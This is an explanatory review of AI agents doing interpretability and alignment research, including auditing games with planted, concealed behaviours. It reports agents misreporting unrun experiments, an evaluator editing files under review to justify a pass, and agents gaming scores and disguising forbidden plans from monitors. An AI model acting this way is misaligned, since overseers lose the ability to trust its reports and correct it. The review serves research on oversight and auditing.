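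MechEvalAgent uses a three-part checklist. For coherence, it checks whether the code carries out the plan and whether the results support the conclusions. For reproducibility, a fresh copy of the model repeats the work from the plan and the code, without seeing the report, and another agent compares the two sets of results. For generalisability, it tries to find the same effect in another model or in new data. This last part is lenient because it allows up to three attempts and one successful example is enough to pass.

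The researchers tested it on 30 projects. Agents produced 20 of these. In ten they tried to reproduce known results, and in the other ten they studied open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. Human researchers wrote the remaining ten projects.

Some of the agents' failures would have been very hard to detect from a written report. Tan described agents that claimed to have run ablation studies, which disable a component to see what changes, but their code contained none. Others claimed to have confirmed a cause, but had used checks that could not show one. In one project on the names task, the "validation" never ran the target model and only checked whether each component was on the list the agent had been given.

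Another agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a proposed circuit for the names task. But when the agent had tested the circuit in isolation, the circuit achieved −4.2% of the full model's performance, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had absorbed the published conclusion during training and repeated it despite its own result. If so, memory can worsen an agent's work as well as inflate its score.

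One of the discrepancies made the agent's result look worse than it was. In a project on acronyms, the agent measured its circuit on only the first 20 examples and reported a correlation of 0.66, while MechEvalAgent got 0.72 using all the examples. The report did not mention that the agent had used only 20, so a reader could not have known how the agent obtained its figure.

The human projects had similar problems. One published repository lacked the code for two of the paper's analyses, and another contained a notebook that would not open. The human projects passed 78.9% of the checks on average, slightly more than the agents' 75.0% on known results and 75.7% on open questions. The clearest difference was that six of the ten human projects reported adequate measures of uncertainty or significance, and none of the 20 agent projects did.

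### Who checks the checker

Bai and colleagues had human experts go through the same checklist. MechEvalAgent's answers matched theirs on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts identified, plus 51 they had missed. One of the 20 it missed was a figure that the research agent presented as an average over several tasks when it came from only one.

MechEvalAgent's 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most checks end in a pass and two reviewers will often agree by chance. If each passed three quarters of the checks at random, they would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of them, which is still lower than MechEvalAgent's figure. Each project also had only one human reviewer, and the three reviewers were among the paper's authors.

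The evidence for running the code is stronger. When the researchers gave the evaluator only the written report, or let it read the code without running it, agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average. These versions failed too many projects because they could not confirm that the code worked. Running everything is also practical, since the full evaluator usually took under half an hour on an agent's project, while a human expert averaged 2.2 hours across all the projects.

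But the evaluator had its own faults. In early versions, it sometimes edited the files it was reviewing to justify a pass, even though its prompt forbade this. It sometimes changed code it was supposed to copy exactly, and it tended to give the benefit of the doubt when a check was ambiguous. The prompt's task restriction had failed, so Bai and colleagues added an interface restriction, limiting the evaluator's access to files and tracking every change. Tan acknowledged in 2025 that his team did not know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent.

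### Honest work that did not answer the question

A project can pass most of these checks and still be poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents could not have remembered the answers, and the papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, could judge the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data a tabular model receives, possibly by using the model's internal activity.

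Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments, a full virtual machine and web access. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them scores of two and one out of six.

The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, and abandoned them after small and unconvincing tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on tables tried several signals from the model's internals, found that none worked, and argued that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". An interpretability agent would make the same mistake if it tested for six possible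 signs of deception, found none, and declared the model honest.

AI reviewers had pointed out this flaw. The agents submitted drafts to them for about 15 rounds of revision, and the reviewer built into the setup never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than running a better experiment. It isn't clear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as good.

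The agents' main problem was poor judgement about what to test and when a question remained open, rather than dishonesty. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no case where the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better result. Subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the project) misreported or invented results five times, and the main agent caught all five, as its instructions required. The agents also gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and supplied code to reproduce every result.

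Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the researchers were also publicly sceptical that AI systems would soon automate AI research. The researchers reran one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and saw most of the same failures, though this agent did find more realistic data. A stronger underlying model might do better, but they could not test Anthropic's strongest, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

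### Errors that reviewers do not see

The human reviewers in these tests could tell that something was wrong, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more concerned about research where reviewers could not. They call a task, such as proving a theorem, crisp if it has clear criteria for success, and fuzzy if it does not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a picture even though they can't fully define what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones where human judgement is systematically wrong.

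On those tasks, training an agent to satisfy human reviewers teaches it to produce work they approve of, including work with mistakes they don't notice, so ordinary review catches only the obvious errors. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, and produce more work than people have time to read. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these problems could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system even if no agent was trying to deceive them. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a mistake, but with a very capable AI, the first clear sign of one might be the harm the AI does after release.

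The argument is about where research could go and rests on few measurements. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, such as a missing ablation, which anyone who reads the code can see. They also give reasons to expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than people's, but do not measure the difference. Still, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a paper on ten measurable failures, cautions that its results may not generalize to open-ended, hard-to-supervise research.

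Reviewers can check much of an interpretability agent's work by measurement, including whether a program runs, whether patching restores an answer and whether a label predicts activations on new inputs. Developers can train an agent on these measurements instead of on human approval, which weakens the pressure to be convincing rather than correct. Deciding whether "bow ties" fairly summarizes a set of pictures takes judgment, but people do it well.

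Describing a component's role in a circuit is harder. Experts' published descriptions of the previous-token head and the value fetchers both turned out to fit poorly. But Haklay and colleagues could show this by running the heads on more text, and a wrong description of a head in GPT-2 does little harm before someone corrects it.

The tasks closest to the purpose of alignment research are the hardest to check. If an agent finds a feature that is active when a model lies in tests, somebody has to judge whether it would also be active during a kind of deception the tests did not include. If an agent searches for a hidden goal and finds none, somebody has to judge whether the search was good enough. Each experiment may be crisp and correct, but the conclusion about the model's safety can still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues list white-box probes, which read a property such as honesty from a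 model's activations, among the indirect measures that raise this problem.

They also warn about combining many pieces of evidence, because the errors may be correlated. Suppose ten agents examine a model and each has a 20% chance of missing a hidden goal. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same SAE and miss the goal only when it has no feature for that goal, the chance that all ten miss it is still 20%. A shared backbone can have the same effect, as with Goodfire's replications. A reviewer who approves all ten reports could therefore be badly overconfident that the model has no hidden goal.

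Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to make agents reliable on such tasks. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can grade, and hope the skill carries over. Or they could break a hard judgement into smaller questions, for example by having two AIs debate a claim until a person only has to settle one disputed step. Some of these questions would still be hard to judge, and existing methods do not cover how to combine answers whose errors are related.

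They suggest testing these methods on research completed after the agent's training data ends, so that the agent can't recall the result and the researchers have something to compare its work with. They also suggest using questions whose answers an expert can mark reliably but a non-expert cannot. Non-experts would review the agent's work with and without a proposed method of oversight, and comparing their reviews with the expert's answer would show whether the method helped them catch the agent's errors.

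## Auditing agents tested on models with planted behaviours

Researchers can measure how often an investigator misses faults by planting known faults in models. In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model and then trains the model not to reveal it. An investigator who doesn't know what the fault is examines the model and reports what seems to be wrong, and the first team checks the report against the fault it planted. When the investigator is an agent, the game tests its overall judgement of the model, which is usually the hardest part of its work to check.

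### From human teams to agents

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's researchers ran an auditing game with human teams. They gave a language model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and trained it to conceal that objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it. In another game that year, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

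People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors to compare many sets of tools. Researchers can restart an agent from the same state as often as they like, so in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025), Anthropic had an investigator agent play the game. The agent could chat with the target, use interpretability tools and search the target's training data. In one run, the agent suspected from the interpretability tools that the target recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by testing the target.

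The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of single runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of ten runs would succeed about 75% of the time. The actual rate was lower either because the runs shared some mistakes or because the combining agent often failed to recognise the right answer.

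Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search tool were key to winning. But the game had only one target model, which Anthropic had also used to develop the agent, so the results may not carry over to other targets. The agent also had trouble keeping track of long investigations, which makes it an imperfect substitute for a human auditor.

The same project produced a red-teaming agent that holds hundreds of parallel conversations with a target model. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it collected. Anthropic used this agent and the investigator in its work on Claude 4, where nobody knew beforehand which behaviours there were to find.

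### AuditBench

*AuditBench* has 56 target models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, each in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular settings. For example, one model writes code that passes the given tests without solving the problem, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only praise but treats everyone else normally.

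The four versions come from two ways of planting a behaviour and two ways of hiding it. Half of the models learned their behaviour from the fictional documents described earlier. The other half learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. After this training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and the conversation-trained models on about 9%.

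Concealment training was meant to make the models more secretive. An automated attacker tried to get confessions out of them, and another language model rewrote any confessions so that they revealed nothing. In the milder version, the models learned to imitate the rewritten answers. In the stricter version, they also learned to avoid the original confessions.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the investigator, could always set the target's system prompt and chat with it. Each of the other 12 configurations added one tool:

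| Type of access | What the agent could use |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | Ordinary messages and system prompts |
| Black-box tools | Write the first words of the target's reply; have the target write the user's messages; have it continue plain text; read reports from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool |
| Scaffolded black-box tools | The first three of these, with another model writing 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time |
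| White-box tools | Two kinds of steering vector; SAE features; the logit lens; an activation oracle |

The agent investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then narrowed its findings to ten guesses. A language model marked the run as a success if any of the guesses described the planted behaviour. The full experiment had 16 runs for each target and configuration, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

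In the first release, Sheshadri and colleagues reported a success rate of about 37% with chat alone and over 50% with the two best tools, both scaffolded black-box tools. They later found an error in the data for the stricter concealment training, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The corrected figures are 35.5% for chat alone and 58.0% for the best tool.

The black-box tools probably work so well because the targets learned to hide their planted behaviours only when answering as an assistant. For example, with chat alone, the agent rarely discovered that one model praises Anthropic's researchers, and none of the white-box tools helped. When a tool made this model write the user's side of the conversation, it produced messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies. With the scaffolded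 version of this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both of which had the milder concealment.

White-box tools had mixed results. They did best on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, again trained on documents and with the milder concealment. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with SAE features, and 14 with the activation oracle. The SAE showed features for AI governance and regulation on generic prompts, so the agent asked the target about AI policy and found the bias. But the agent also succeeded in 15 runs with each of two scaffolded black-box tools, so it did not need access to the target's internals.

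This kind of target was also the easiest. Across all configurations, the agent succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment, compared with 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stricter concealment. On the harder group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A benchmark containing only the easier group would have made several tools look much more useful than they were.

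The most successful tools in these tests need no access to the target's weights or activations, so a restricted agent could use them through an interface that only exchanges text. But they need unusual control over the format of that text, which a company may not offer to outside auditors.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by running each one on a fixed set of prompts and having a language model look for evidence of the planted behaviour in the output. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent find it. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

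Agents don't use good tools enough. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the target model continue plain text, it never did. It also used some tools badly. When it could write the first words of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded tools avoid much of this problem because another model writes a large and varied set of prompts for them.

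Tools can also distract the agent. When it read Petri's reports, it questioned the target only about a third as often as when it had chat alone. In half of the runs with reports, it used its questions to follow up ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Targets steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. On the easiest group of targets, Petri lowered the success rate by five percentage points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

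The last explanation is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence. For the model that cheats on coding tests, the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who knew about the cheating would see the connection immediately, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. In one of the tests without the agent, the judge already knew the behaviour, so part of the gap comes from how Sheshadri and colleagues measured the tools.

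A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model, might close some of this gap. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve. But a stronger agent would still need a way to tell a true confession from one that steering produced.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

The white-box tools' successes may also depend on the behaviours being planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues' *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether such tools help an agent understand behaviours that models already have. They ran models on prompts from real users, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected responses, and had an agent edit the prompts to find what caused those responses.

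In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the code returned 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of working through the arithmetic.

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some conditions, Opus 4.8 could also call a white-box tool up to five times (an activation oracle, an SAE, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary words). None of the tools made its predictions better than reading the conversation alone did. The result was the same for both target models, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced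 Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

This is strong evidence against using the tools for this task, especially as Karvonen also led the work that introduced activation oracles. The tools sometimes revealed relevant information, such as something the target had memorised, but they misled Claude in other cases, and the two effects cancelled out.

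The tools' output usually referred to both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but it almost never included a statement that one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. Claude had to infer the other links from which ideas appeared near each other, and it could do this about as well from the conversation.

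This helps explain why activation oracles did better in the best *AuditBench* cases. A planted behaviour often produces activations about a subject the prompt doesn't mention, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, knowing the subject was enough to suggest the right questions. The cause of Gemma's mistake was visible in the prompt but hard to pick out from everything else there. The tools seem more useful for finding a subject to investigate than for establishing a cause.

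Even the value of natural-language autoencoders for suggesting what to investigate is uncertain. Karvonen and colleagues reviewed four published cases in which such an autoencoder had suggested an explanation for a model's behaviour. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Claude could guess the explanation in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. However, someone had already noticed these behaviours, whereas an auditor may not know that anything is wrong.

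Claude also could not patch activations or steer the target in this study, because doing either would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The study therefore provides little evidence about agents that intervene on a model. Barez and colleagues cite it for their similar conclusion, mentioned earlier. It supports that conclusion for reading activations, but not for every white-box method.

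Other tests of activation oracles have also been disappointing. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that the public Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to prove wrong, and gave confident but made-up answers when pressed for specifics.

### Why planted faults may be easier or harder to find

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their targets may be unusually easy to audit. Training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, while a fault that develops over all of training might be spread much more widely. Each planted behaviour also began as a short description, so a short guess can match it, but a fault that nobody designed may have no such description.

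Researchers who plant a fault in a model still have the version from before they planted it. They can train an activation oracle on that clean version and use it to examine the altered one. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues instead trained an oracle on a model that already had an unwanted behaviour, and the oracle became unreliable at identifying models with the same behaviour. This is a serious problem for auditing a new frontier model, because if a fault developed during its original training, there would be no clean version on which to train the oracle.

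In other ways, planted faults could be harder to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning, whereas an accidental fault may be easy to see. For example, because of an error in their benchmark's training data, some target models answered and then went on to write the user's next message. The researchers found this by having a language model scan 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for behaviour they had not planted. It appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all of them from models with the stricter concealment training.

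They found that fault by reading ordinary output, without white-box tools. The other unexpected behaviours that the scan flagged were too rare to reproduce reliably. So we can't say in general whether natural faults are easier or harder to detect than planted ones, and we can't infer the success rate on natural faults from the rate on planted ones.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose 10% of models have a hidden fault, and an audit finds half of these faults and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a fault, and the audit finds 50 of them. The other 950 get a clean result, but 50 of these have a fault. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to 50/950, or about 5.3%.

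In general, if *p* is the share of models with a fault, *s* the share of those faults that the audit finds, and *f* the share of sound models for which it raises a false alarm, then

P(fault | clean result) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

With *p* at 10% and no false alarms, the results are:

| Share of faults that the audit finds | Probability of a fault after a clean result |
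|---|---|
| 22%, the average for *AuditBench*'s hardest group | 8.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 58%, the best tool on *AuditBench* | 4.5% |
| 91% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

If the risk of a serious hidden fault starts at 10%, an audit has to find about nine in ten such faults before a clean result lowers the risk to 1%. The two *AuditBench* rows also use a lenient standard, counting a run as a success if any one of its guesses is right. The 10% is an assumption, because nobody knows how many deployed models have a serious hidden fault. A developer who started with a higher estimate would still have a higher one after a clean result.

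Repeating the audit helps only if the runs don't all miss the same faults, as with the ten agents in the previous section. Four clean results lower the probability of a fault to 0.7% if each run has an independent 50% chance of finding any fault, but leave it at 5.3% if every run misses the same half. *AuditBench* suggests something between these two cases. With chat alone, the agent reliably found flattery but hardly ever found the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers, and a single average success rate hides this difference.

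Repeating an audit with different tools should therefore help more than repeating it with the same ones, if the tools miss different faults. Researchers are still developing new tools. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) uses *AuditBench*'s agent to test a way of training models to report behaviours they have learned. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes a limited number of a target's parameters on a small, fixed dataset, which can bring out a hidden behaviour even if nobody knows what triggers it. An agent would need permission to change the target's weights, at least on a copy, to use this method. The method's developers say it needs further evaluation against other auditing methods.

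### Ten guesses and false alarms

The calculation above assumed no false alarms, but *AuditBench* doesn't measure them. Every target model has a planted behaviour, and the agent is told to find it and finish with ten guesses. If the guesses are all different, at most about one can be right. Assuming one correct guess in each successful run, only about 6% of the guesses would be right even with the best tool. An agent with the same instructions would presumably also make ten guesses about a model with nothing wrong with it.

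Some guesses counted as wrong may describe something real. Llama had quirks before anyone altered it, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them. For example, an agent that reported that a target was writing the user's messages would have been right but got no credit. So the share of unmatched guesses isn't a false alarm rate either.

In a real audit, somebody has to check each guess. Suppose this check confirms every true guess and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. If an agent made ten independent false guesses about a sound model, the chance of a false alarm would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Among the 1,000 models in the earlier example, the audit would correctly flag 50 faulty ones and wrongly flag about 86 of the 900 sound ones, so only a little more than a third of its alarms would be right. If the check wrongly confirmed 5% of false guesses, about 40% of sound models would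 be wrongly flagged.

If the agent made fewer guesses, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss some of the faults it now ranks low on its list. Researchers could measure this trade-off by adding models with no planted fault to the benchmark, such as copies of Llama fine-tuned only on ordinary conversations, and allowing the agent to report that it found nothing. They would then know how often it raised an alarm about these models and how often it missed a planted fault.

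## Weaker agents investigating stronger models

A developer who worries about what an investigator agent could do might give it a backbone model too weak to be dangerous and have it study a much stronger target model. A weak backbone limits the agent's capabilities, so the protection would remain even if the agent ignored its instructions or escaped its interface.

For this to work, some level of ability has to be high enough for the job and low enough to be safe. Let *m*(*T*) be the least ability an agent needs to investigate a target *T* properly, and *d* the ability at which the agent itself becomes dangerous. The proposal works only while

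*m*(*T*) < *d*

Danger depends on which skills an agent combines, so a single number is a simplification. But the inequality still shows that the proposal could fail if *m*(*T*) rises as developers build stronger targets, because *d* does not rise with it.

When OpenAI used models to label neurons in 2023, it expected the explanations to improve as the models did. A developer who keeps the investigator weak gives up that improvement.

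### What counts as weaker

An investigator can be smaller than its target, less capable in general, or less knowledgeable about a particular subject. These often go together, but not always.

Size means the number of parameters. GPT-2 XL, the usual target in OpenAI's project, has 1.5 billion. Atkinson and Feucht give a supposed figure of 1.75 trillion for GPT-4, the investigator that wrote the labels, so it was probably more than a thousand times larger than the target. Size is a poor guide to ability across model generations. For example, Qwen3.5-2B is only slightly larger than GPT-2 XL but far more capable.

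General ability is harder to measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a common measure that combines many kinds of test into one score. The gap is the target's score minus the investigator's, *c*ₜ − *c*ᵢ, so it is positive when the investigator is weaker.

Two models with the same score can have learned different things. A small model trained on medical text might recognise a feature for a rare lung disease that a stronger general model would label "illness".

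In most experiments on interpretability agents, the investigator was the stronger model. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.1 both studied GPT-2. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model used for *AuditBench*'s investigator, is newer and probably more capable than the Llama model it examined. Success in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that an agent could investigate a model stronger than itself.

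### The case for a weak investigator

The case for using weaker agents begins with the claim that reading a model's internals takes less ability than producing its behaviour. Suppose a model can prove difficult theorems, and one of its features is active during proofs by contradiction. To label that feature, an agent has to recognise a proof by contradiction, which is much easier than finding one.

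But the agent can only recognise concepts it has. An agent that knew no French could not have corrected the one-shot label for the informal-French feature. OpenAI warned that some neurons might represent concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. A weak agent would have this problem even with concepts that experts and stronger models know well.

A defender could reply that nobody has to explain an advanced concept from scratch. In a 32-layer network where every unit combines just two units from the layer below, describing a unit in the last layer in terms of the first would take 2³¹ references, about two billion, but describing it in terms of the layer just below would take two. An agent that worked upwards from the first layer would face only small steps.

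Each short description relies on the labels beneath it, which may be wrong. If a chain of 31 labels leads up to a unit and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, all of them are right only about 20% of the time. Somebody also has to check the assembled explanation, which may be too long for anyone to read.

Experiments can replace some of the reasoning that a weak agent can't do. An agent that doesn't know what an attention head contributes can patch the head and look at the result. But it still has to choose an informative experiment and draw the right conclusion. Weaker models seem to be bad at this, as Qwen was in the tests of HyVE. A capable target might also behave differently when it can tell it is being studied, and a weak agent would be less likely to notice the change.

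Weak agents are cheap, so a developer can run many at once. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the price of one label from Claude, a developer could buy six from Llama. The extra labels help if the agents make different mistakes, but if none of the agents can process French, all six will fail to identify a feature that responds to French text.

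A group of weak agents may also be less safe than its members. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Anthropic compared single agents with teams and found that teams can be more effective but less aligned.

### How labels changed with model size

OpenAI's project included the first tests in which researchers varied the strength of the investigator and the target separately. They changed in turn the size of the model that wrote the labels, the model that simulated activations from those labels, and the target. According to Atkinson and Feucht, scores rise slowly as the labelling model grows and "plummet" as the target grows.

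Scores probably fell without any target being stronger than its investigator, since GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Something about the larger targets made them harder to label, whatever the gap in strength. The results look bad for weak investigators only in that they suggest a developer could not easily make up for a larger target with a larger investigator.

OpenAI suggested that depth might explain the result. Larger models tend to have more layers, and scores were lower in later layers even within GPT-2 XL. Neurons in larger models may also respond to more unrelated concepts, or to subtler ones, which a short label can't cover. The score depends on the simulator as well as the label, and the best simulator was still worse than people at predicting activations, so some accurate labels of complicated neurons may have scored badly.

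The drop is therefore not inevitable. OpenAI could raise scores without a stronger investigator, either by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its labels or by training targets with a different activation function (the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation).

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features avoid part of the problem with neurons because each feature is supposed to represent one concept. EleutherAI found that open models label these features reasonably well, though somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This fits the earlier finding that a better investigator helps a little. It doesn't test the effect of the target's strength, which would require SAEs of similar quality on targets of very different strength.

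*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* comes closer to varying both the investigator and the target. Its researchers fine-tuned several explainer models on several targets to describe what a feature represents, which parts of the model affect the output, and which parts of the input do. On all three tasks, they found evidence of privileged access, an advantage that a model has in explaining its own computations. So a model's success as an investigator depends partly on how similar it is to the target, as well as on its strength. This is a problem for the proposal because the most similar investigator to a dangerous model would be a copy of that model.

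### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The most substantial recent evidence comes from a different kind of alignment research, in which agents train other models to behave better (Chen et al., August 2026). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the targets in the main experiments were open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, so here too the agents were much stronger than the models they trained.

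For each of ten alignment failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They started from a literature survey written by other agents. An agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the target for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read one another's results and code on a shared forum.

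Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. If *b* is the target's score on a benchmark before training and *s* its score afterwards, with 1 as a perfect score, the share of the gap that the method closed is

(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so uneven progress lowers it. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. A method that left any benchmark at or below its starting point scored zero.

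The best methods closed these shares of the gap, according to Chen and colleagues:

| Failure | What the target does wrong | Target | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
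| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps for advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
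| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

These scores come from the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark per failure hidden, and the leading method beat the untrained target on all ten. The methods they selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also usually reduced bad behaviour in Petri, the automated red-teaming tool, which nobody had used to choose them. A developer could perhaps study a small model and apply the fix to a larger one, but the larger models here had at most 14 billion parameters.

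Using several benchmarks turned out to be essential. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap. They also tested the method on two prompt-injection benchmarks that the team had never been scored on. It closed only 2% of the gap on one, and on the other the target did worse than before training.

The check on general ability ruled out a collapse but could easily miss a smaller loss. A method failed only if the trained model's range of statistical uncertainty lay entirely below the original's. With only a few hundred questions per test, a score could fall by about 11 to 13 percentage points without the method failing. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

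### The comparison with human researchers

For a human baseline, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours per idea and had already written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the proposals of six human researchers closed 20% on average. The agents' average is based on the winners of long searches, and the human average on ordinary submissions. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

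The human researchers also never saw how their ideas performed. They wrote down ideas for Chen and colleagues to implement, while the agents could test a method, see what went wrong and try again about 150 times. A weak result on one benchmark was enough to reduce a human idea's score to zero, and its inventor had no chance to fix it. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' figure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the results as a direct comparison. They see them as evidence that people could choose the benchmarks, leave the search to agents and refine what the agents find.

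In a separate test, 30 runs started from a human idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

The same study has some evidence on running many agents in parallel. In one run on sycophancy, agents that shared results closed 23% of the gap, compared with 17% for agents that could not, though repeated runs varied by more than this difference. Sharing did not keep the agents' ideas varied. When five agents working on jailbreaks each started from a different human idea, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. On sycophancy, 98% of all proposals used the same basic technique. This lack of variety is tolerable when a benchmark can be used to identify the best method. In an audit for unknown faults, the agents would need to look in different places, and there would be no score to show which agent was right.

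### Cheating

After the runs, a monitor searched the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 transcripts (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three in its run, and none was among the winning methods.

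The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not. The monitor was also the same model as the agents it reviewed. A weaker model trying to catch a stronger one cheating would depend even more on the stronger model writing down its plans.

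### A weaker model training a stronger one

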